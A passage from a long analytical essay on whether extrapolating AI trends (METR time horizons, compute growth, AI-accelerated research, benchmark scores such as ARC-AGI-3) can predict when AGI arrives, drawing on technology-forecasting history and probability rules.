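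People who extrapolate reach different dates. METR suggested in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR described an eight-parameter model in the group's *Notes*. It projects that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. By November, Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027.

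Errors multiply when a forecaster predicts one measure from another. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's version of the ECI to predict that Mythos would have a time horizon of about six hours at an 80% success rate. METR later measured half that.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of this kind with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its real work and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, real research work would trail the benchmark by 20 months (at four months per doubling) or almost three years (at seven). Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. A growing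 gap is a worse problem for the trend argument than a large but constant one, because it means that ability at real work takes longer to double than the benchmark trend implies. But four months is a short period to judge by, and Todd's miss suggests that part of the gap comes from estimates that were already too high.

### How long the inputs can grow

The trend will hold only if companies keep finding money, chips, electricity, data and new ideas at roughly the present rate. Epoch AI thinks the trends in compute, power and cost "appear set to continue through 2030", but its own figures give several reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow before then.

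The supply of chips could slow the growth of training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, while the compute used to train the largest models grows about fivefold. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world total because other organisations own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects that the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, and after that their growth would depend on total production. If training compute then grew only as fast as chip sales, its doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to nine.

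Even 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power would be expensive. With chips improving by 49% a year per dollar, spending would have to rise by about 68% a year. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion in about four and a half years, a little under a tenth of what the world now produces annually. Investors might pay that if AI earned enough along the way, so the trend depends on AI becoming very profitable well before it becomes general.

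Companies have also trained each model for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense because a company that started later, with better chips and methods, could still finish first. On current trends, training runs for the leading models will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

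Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would need data centres large enough to hold them. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would grow about 2.2-fold a year, well short of 3.6-fold. Unless someone builds a much bigger site by then, companies will have to train one model across several sites.

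Long construction times make the near future easier to predict. Most of the gigawatt data centers that will train models in 2028 must already be under construction or in planning, but a forecast for 2035 relies on investment decisions that nobody has made yet.

Data is harder to quantify. People have written a limited amount of text, and the largest models have already learned from much of it. Developers add text that other models write, and they use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check a program or a mathematical proof more easily than a diplomat's advice, so a shortage of data could slow progress in some kinds of work long before others. Reinforcement learning started with a tiny share of the computing budget, so companies could increase it much faster than the budget itself, but they can't keep doing so once it takes a large share.

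### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these limits would make the curve flatter. Automated research could make it steeper, since AI that helps to design its successors adds to the supply of ideas. Even a gradual change in the doubling time has a large effect. If the doubling time stays at four months, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours grows to 2,000 hours in 37 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, this takes 25 months, and if each takes 10% more, it takes 57. In the accelerating case, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. Real growth can't continue like that for long, so some limit would have to slow it before then.

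The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

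METR guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, according to a summary by Globaia. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found that the AI was mostly assisting researchers and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. When METR included other companies' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR isn't sure which figure is more accurate, because the lower one may reflect how closely other companies had tuned their earlier models to the tests. Outsiders can check the public index scores, but they have to trust METR's claim that AI is the main cause.

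A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers, as Cotra (2026) works out in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose compute supplied a fraction c of earlier progress and still contributes at the same rate. To double the overall rate of progress, methods must then improve (2 − c)/(1 − c) times as fast, which is 2.5 times if c is a third and 3 times if it is a half. Improving methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute), so with the same computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra assumes methods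 must improve two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that after several months about ten times as much labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times.

The agreement is striking, but the estimate depends heavily on squaring the speed-up. If labour counted for 70% and experiments for 30%, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods would need 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.3. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

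Cotra and Mowshowitz point out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts far more powerful systems less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". He breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first link has turned out much stronger than he expected, but the second is doubtful. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power refutes economists who expected a bottleneck almost at once, but Davidson thinks later bottlenecks were always more plausible. Some methods may also work only in larger models, in which case research would have to wait for more chips.

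### Assumptions stated openly

Google DeepMind has stated its assumptions about how AGI will be developed more explicitly than most laboratories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists these assumptions because its safety plans depend on them. The paper defines AGI as a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

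Their first assumption is that current methods, broadly interpreted, can exceed human ability, since the team sees no "fundamental blockers" at that level. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which they credit with an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any person's. AlphaFold is good evidence against a general ceiling at human level, but it does only one job, so it is weak evidence that the same methods will produce a system able to do most jobs.

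They are "highly uncertain" about dates but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They also find it plausible, based on economic models of growth, that automated research will set off a runaway acceleration. They don't give a probability for either claim, and they don't need one for their purpose. If AGI might arrive by 2030, a safety team has reason to prefer measures it could apply quickly to current systems, even if 2045 is more likely.

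The last assumption, continuity, is the closest to the trend argument. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. Their evidence is that AI progress hasn't looked discontinuous so far. The assumption doesn't limit how much progress can happen in a year, because the inputs might start growing much faster. It therefore supports the link between resources and ability but doesn't predict when AGI would be built.

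METR's finding at Anthropic shows how hard continuity is to test. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which looks like a break in the relationship between inputs and progress. But if AI's own work counts as research effort, that input also rose steeply, and continuity still holds. Shah and colleagues rely heavily on continuity because they plan to find the flaws in their safety methods by testing them on each generation of models before the next one arrives.

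## How well extrapolation has predicted technology

Every trend argument for AGI assumes that a past growth rate will continue. Researchers can't test that assumption on AGI in advance, but they can test it on technologies whose later history is known, which forecasters call hindcasting. For example, they can extrapolate from transistor prices up to 1975 to predict the price in 1985, then compare the prediction with the actual price.

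### Beer, aluminium and transistors

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six formulas would have predicted the past costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware and beer, using records covering 10 to 39 years. The best-known formula is a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The main alternative is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, and in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

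Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also put Wright's law only slightly ahead, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Nagy and colleagues can explain the near-tie because production of almost every technology in their data grew roughly exponentially. If total production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as production^(−w), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg.

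The two laws differ on what happens if people stop making a technology. Under Moore's law, progress depends only on time and is, in the words of Nagy and colleagues, "inexorable", whereas under Wright's law, costs stop falling when the factories close. The data can't show which law is right, because production of these technologies rarely fell much. Extrapolating by the calendar has therefore worked for technologies that people kept making in ever larger numbers, which isn't evidence that progress continues regardless of what people do.

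Steady progress can also hide growing effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution had shrunk by about 7% a year, and research productivity had also declined in farming and medicine. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept hiring more researchers. Growth in AI training compute has a similar weakness, since most of it comes from higher spending.

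Exponential improvement is more common than people tend to think. Bill Gates once called it rare and said that information technology had "spoiled" everyone, but Nagy and colleagues also found it in beer brewing and gas pipelines, though at a much slower rate than in computing. Steady exponential improvement in AI is therefore not suspicious in itself.

### How errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how far such forecasts tend to miss. They began with 66 technologies, kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so one that raises the cost in a given year also raises the starting point for every later year.

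In its simplest form, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the volatility, or typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks adding up, and the second comes from the error in estimating the trend, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. Six years of data contain five yearly changes, so m is 5. The standard error is then K√(5 + 5) ≈ 3.2K at five years and K√(20 + 80) = 10K at 20 years.

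The practical effect depends on how fast the technology improves. The table applies the formula to two of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, for a forecast 20 years ahead based on six years of data.

| | Solar modules | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in cost per year | about 10% | about 39% |
| Volatility K | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Expected fall over 20 years | 7-fold | 22,000-fold |
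| Typical error in the cost | factor of 4.5 | factor of 11 |
| The same error in years of progress | 15 years | 5 years |

The transistor forecast is further off on price but much closer on date, because transistor prices fall by a factor of 11 in about five years. Extrapolating fast trends therefore gives more accurate dates than the large errors in level would suggest.

The real errors were larger than the simple formula predicts because good and bad years tend to come in runs. This roughly doubled the squared errors, making a typical error about 1.4 times as large. Longer records reduce the formula's error at 20 years, from 10K with five yearly changes to 6.7K with 16. Progress was slightly slower than predicted in forecasts of more than 11 years, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

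The same calculation can be done roughly for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the rate of improvement, at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year, which would make K about 0.92. With seven years of data, a forecast five years ahead would typically miss the horizon by a factor of 15, but the date by only 2.3 years, or a little over three with the correction for runs. The exact figures are unreliable, because this applies a rule about prices to a trend faster than that of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample. Still, a forecast of 2031 should probably be read as a range from about 2028 to 2034, even if nothing unusual happens.

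The test has two weaknesses as a guide to AGI. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They could do that because they knew how the story ended, whereas a forecaster in 1960 might well have expected nuclear power to get cheaper. (Experts did no better here. For decades, their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.)

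The other, more serious weakness is that the data cover products that people already made and sold, so the test shows how well a trend predicts the price of an existing thing. Forecasting AGI means predicting when something new will first exist, and none of the 6,391 forecasts did that. Even for existing products, the unit being priced changes over time. A 1990 television was far better than a 1950 one, and Farmer and Lafond think such changes made their forecasts worse. METR's scale has the same problem, since Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps on it are not equally hard. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but point out that it is a statistical estimate, unlike the number of transistors on a chip.

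### Exponentials and S-curves

Growth that has been steady for sixty years can still slow sharply. Henry Adams, whom Fisher and Severini treat as a forerunner of the singularity writers, estimated that the world's coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. At that pace, output would have grown about 4,000-fold from 1900 to 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold.

Growth that starts out exponential and then levels off follows an S-curve. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), this is the shape that technology forecasters use most. The physicist Theodore Modis gives the simplest version in Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*:

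X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half the ceiling, and a sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is almost exactly M × e^(a(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. When the S-curve is at a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds the S-curve's value by a proportion of p/(1 − p), which is 1% when the S-curve is at 1% of its ceiling, 15% at 13%, and 100% at the halfway point.

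Modis thinks most people would notice a 15% gap between an S-curve and an exponential. By then the quantity has about sevenfold growth left. But noticing the gap requires measurements more precise than 15%. METR's horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so an S-curve in that data might not stand out until it was about halfway up. Even in good data, the bend can take a long time to show. Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does.

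The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population between 1900 and 2009, and it was already flattening. When he used the past 2,000 years instead, the curve rose to a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. He put the uncertainty on that number at up to 75% either way, which is too small to explain the difference between the two curves.

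Ray Kurzweil doesn't deny any of this, but he expects a chain of new methods to keep the important trends going until after the singularity. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also flattens. The air speed record fits Modis's argument. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, which reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody has been willing to pay for the next method, so the record still stands.

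The two men used the same data. Modis had combined 15 timelines of history into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used them in his book to show that change was accelerating. Modis then fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones, and both matched the past almost equally well. The exponential predicted the next milestone in 2009, another in 2015, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078.

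World-changing milestones did not arrive every six days in 2022. That counts against the exponential fit, but only mildly, because Modis thought its dates could be wrong by more than 20 years. He also admitted that one of the timelines consisted of his own guesses, and that the milestones might cluster near the present only because people remember recent events better.

Modis's own forecasts have a mixed record. A curve he fitted to figures up to 1988 predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths. By 1995 it had roughly done so, though many experts had feared far worse. But he also wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, and it later passed 90%. He could answer that a second S-curve began after the first, since he expected new growth to follow a decade or so of stagnation. That answer is as hard to refute as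 Kurzweil's chain of new methods, because he could always add another curve.

There is now a similar dispute about METR's graph. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, so growth should already have been slowing. An S-curve turns at half its ceiling, so the ceiling here would be about twice the mid-2025 horizon, or somewhere near four hours. The S-curve fitted the data far more closely than METR's exponential did, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, although the two fits had been optimised for different things.

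Within months, METR roughly estimated a new model at 12 hours, and even the lower end of its range was above five hours. Again, a formula that fitted past data closely had forecast poorly. Nagy and colleagues had seen this when one of their six formulas fitted old data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

Ge and colleagues said that data alone could not rule out either curve and that they only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was. They also proposed a model in which a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of many such curves, each starting later than the last, looks roughly exponential until the final one bends. This is a mathematical version of Kurzweil's chain, and it makes explicit that the trend continues only if people keep inventing technologies that start new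 curves. In their fit, the reasoning curve would start to bend in June 2026. METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown yet.

Knowing that growth must end eventually isn't enough to predict when it will. Astral Codex Ten collects other cases where forecasters predicted a levelling-off too early. Official forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would stop growing, but installations kept growing. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would steady, but in several countries they kept falling. Like the coal example, these cases are hand-picked, and together they show only that forecasters can err in both directions.

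### AI forecasts that were too high and too low

Early predictions about AI were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Simon was generalising from a few impressive programs rather than extending a measured trend, so his failure is better evidence against trusting confident experts than against extrapolation.

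Kurzweil extended measured trends, and his record is in dispute. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) mentions that he rated his own predictions 86% accurate in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. His best-known forecast, that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, has three years left.

Recent forecasts of AI test scores have been too low more often than too high. Epoch AI compared the 2025 results with predictions that 421 people made in an AI Digest survey around the start of that year.

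| | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

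This is a good record for a single year, especially in mathematics, although some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath score to 24%. Among the tests, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, and Epoch AI's reading of the written reasons suggests that many people had not extended the existing trend. Extending the trend would not have produced an accurate revenue forecast. The starting figure was out of date, but even the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have reached only $19 billion with the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents expected, whereas revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

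The respondents were mostly junior people in AI who had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it later predicted the year's results at least as well as those who expected it sooner. The two groups also disagree about how much the benchmarks matter, so someone can predict next year's benchmarks correctly and still be badly wrong about AGI.

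Panels with more experience did worse. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three of them. That makes the jump look smaller, but AI still reached the level forecast for 2030 almost immediately. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

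Their forecasts of METR's time horizon also underestimated progress. Before the survey closed, AI had already made most of the progress that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected by the end of 2026. The superforecasters' median forecast, 3.5 hours, was barely higher than the experts'.

The institute's panel also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. This happened in 2026. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI. If the chance was the same every year for 15 years, 60% overall means about 6% a year, so the panel evidently did not expect this so soon, although the early result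 does not make its forecast wrong.

In 2026, both a simple extrapolation of AI progress and an expert's higher forecast were too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from that January, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra guessed 24, with a one in five chance of more than 40. By early March a model had reached about 12 hours, and by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person a working week, or about 40 hours.

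Other recent forecasts were too high. Naam compared the horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, with the tasks that AI completes in real research at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as the real ones. Most of the underestimates concern tests that a computer can mark, while the overestimates concern real work or AGI itself. Revenue is the exception, since customers were paying for real work and nearly everyone's forecast was too low.

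### Forecasting without a trend

Someone who distrusts all of these curves can still make an estimate from the bare fact that people have been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and have not succeeded (by any demanding definition). The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the outset that every value of that chance, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. After n failures, the probability of at least one success in the next k trials is

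k / (n + k + 1)

There have been 70 years of failure, and 74 years remain until 2100. The rule gives 74/145, or 51%.

But consider what the same rule would have told somebody in 1956. It would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year, 91% within ten years and 99% by now. No sensible person would have started there. Tom Davidson, who studies AI forecasting, uses a more cautious starting point, a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. If the first-year chance is 1/F, the formula becomes

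k / (n + k + F − 1)

With F = 2, the formula is Laplace's rule. With F = 300, it gives 74/443, or 17%. The starting assumption has the same effect as adding imaginary failures before 1956. Laplace's rule adds one, while Davidson adds 299, which outnumber the 70 real failures.

| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance of AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson) | 17% |
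| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |

The starting assumption determines the answer because 70 failures are weak evidence about small probabilities. If the true chance were 1% a year, 70 failures in a row would happen about half the time. If it were 0.1%, they would happen 93% of the time. Nobody could use the record so far to confidently tell which chance is right, yet the first implies a 52% chance of AGI by 2100 and the second 7%.

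Neither version allows for the possibility that AGI will never come. Whatever the value of F, the formula approaches 100% as k grows, as do the gamma curves fitted to survey answers. Suppose someone in 1956 had set aside a 10% chance for "never" and applied one of the two rules to the other 90%. Davidson's probability of AGI by 2100 would fall from 17% to 15%. Laplace's would fall from 51% to 6%, because someone who expected success almost immediately should take 70 years of failure as strong evidence that AGI will never come.

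Both rules also give 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026, and they would give the same answers if no computer had ever learned to play chess or write a sentence. If trials are counted by effort instead of by year, Laplace's rule gives about even odds of success by the time total effort has doubled. If the field did as much work in the next ten years as in its whole history, the odds would be even by 2036 rather than by about 2100.

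Astral Codex Ten applies nearly the same arithmetic to the trend itself, using "Lindy's law", a rule of thumb for cases of complete ignorance. Under this rule, something that has lasted n years has an even chance of lasting another n. Rapid AI scaling began around 2019, so the default guess is that it will continue for another seven years, and the chance that it stops within two is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

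If we knew nothing else, we would therefore guess that rapid growth will continue for seven more years and that AGI won't arrive for another 70 or so. Doubling every seven months for seven years gives 12 doublings, which would take the horizon from a working week to about 80 working years. Both guesses can be right only if a system could complete a task that long, equal to about two human careers, without being generally intelligent.

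## Whether progress on measured tasks adds up to general intelligence

An AI system that could finish an 80-year software project might still be unable to run a kitchen or calm an angry customer. The last step of the trend argument infers AGI from a high enough score, so it depends on how well the measured tasks represent everything else people do.

### What a sample of tasks can show

A fairly small test could be strong evidence of generality if the tasks were a fair sample. If a system completed 300 tasks drawn at random from all the work people do, its true failure rate would probably be below 1%. A system that fails at 1% of human tasks would have only a 5% chance of completing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). But no benchmark is a random sample of human work, because designers choose tasks that they can write down, run on a computer and mark easily.

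Choosing test tasks that are easy to mark probably favours AI. Reinforcement learning needs a quick way to tell success from failure, so companies can most easily train models on the same kinds of task. Suppose 40% of human tasks are easy to mark, and a system completes 95% of those but only 30% of the rest. It would score 95% on a test of the easy-to-mark tasks, but could do only 56% of all tasks. Raising its test score to 99% would bring that share to only about 58% if it got no better at the other tasks.

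Tests for people can use a narrow sample of tasks because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who is good at hard mathematics can nearly always fill in a form. AI systems don't follow this pattern. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's reported results for its GPT-6 Astra model: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, but very few office workers would do better at research mathematics than at operating a computer.

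### The tree and the moon

The AI critic Hubert Dreyfus often compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports steady progress towards the moon. The man does get higher, but he can't climb past the top of the tree. The comparison applies only if some ability is beyond the reach of present methods, and critics who have named such an ability have often had to withdraw the claim within a few years.

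ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests made up of puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. In June 2024, it announced that progress towards AGI had stalled, and wrote that language models memorise patterns of reasoning but "cannot generate new reasoning based on novel situations" (ARC Prize, 2024). A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, pointed out that a chart of GPT models' scores on the second test, ARC-AGI-2, "would mostly just be a flat line". By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's results page. On the original test, ARC-AGI-1, the best models score 98.5%. The two people who tried that test's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

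ARC Prize had also said that AI needed new ideas, and it can fairly claim that some arrived three months later with the first reasoning models. The critics were right that something was missing, but they didn't expect companies to find it so quickly.

Another forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argued that failing the test shows a system isn't AGI, while passing doesn't show that it is. This is logically sound, because a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But if failing is evidence against generality, passing must be some evidence for it. If you think a new system has a 20% chance of being general, that a general system would certainly pass, and that a narrower one would have a 30% chance of passing, then a pass should raise your estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 45%. If a narrower system would have a 90% chance of passing, your estimate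 should rise only to 22%. Passing a test is therefore much weaker evidence of generality once people learn that narrower systems can pass it.

### Breadth without novelty

Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult questions that experts wrote in a wide range of academic subjects. In January 2025, when Phan and colleagues introduced it, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

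Part of that rise occurred because the exam's makers threw out questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so scores had to start low however much those models knew. Fable 5.2 could also use tools, which the 2025 models could not. Even so, probably nobody alive could answer three-quarters of the questions, so the result is good evidence of broad academic knowledge and reasoning. It is weaker evidence that a system can discover something new, because the person who wrote each question already knew the answer. The exam also hardly tests whether a system can decide for itself what to work on, because each question is fully specified.

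### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize built its third test to measure how a system copes with something unfamiliar. The player enters a simple turn-based game with no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public took part in the trials, and ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two versions of the "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard version, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a version that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long sessions. The gap was wider when ARC Prize set the model to reason only a little, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%.

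The 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, because the added software held no information about the games and only let the model retain what it had already worked out, as the human players could. Constantin (2026) attributes the higher figure to this software, but the title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates its role. The standard version is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

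Astra also learned efficiently. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could complete the games.

OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6, scored 7.78% in July, presumably with the standard harness. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic were above 97%. But an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of that last drop. Still, a system can do very well on one test of unfamiliar problems and very poorly on the next.

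ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is one part of intelligence. He adds that the "general" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

To get round this, François Chollet, who created the series, has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is much more demanding than passing any one test, because designers look for the system's weaknesses instead of choosing tasks that are convenient to mark. ARC Prize is now working on its next generation of tests. If its designers could find no more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, including tasks away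 from a computer, that would be strong evidence of generality.

### A proof nobody had written

In September 2026, the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Two months later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with a different model, Anthropic's Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

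The proof is far stronger evidence of novelty than any exam score, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the model also couldn't have succeeded just by sounding like an expert.

The proof is weaker evidence that AI can work independently. Alpöge, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which is closer to a collaboration than to a machine working alone. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, looks more independent. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so the origin of the main idea is in dispute.

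Neither proof adds much evidence of broad ability, since both are in mathematics, where a computer can check even the hardest work. AGI Society also notes that an internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. One company can therefore have several impressive systems but no single system that does everything they do.

### Landgrebe and Smith on benchmarks

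Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, think rising scores largely show that developers have become good at raising scores. They appeal to Goodhart's law, which is usually taken to mean that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

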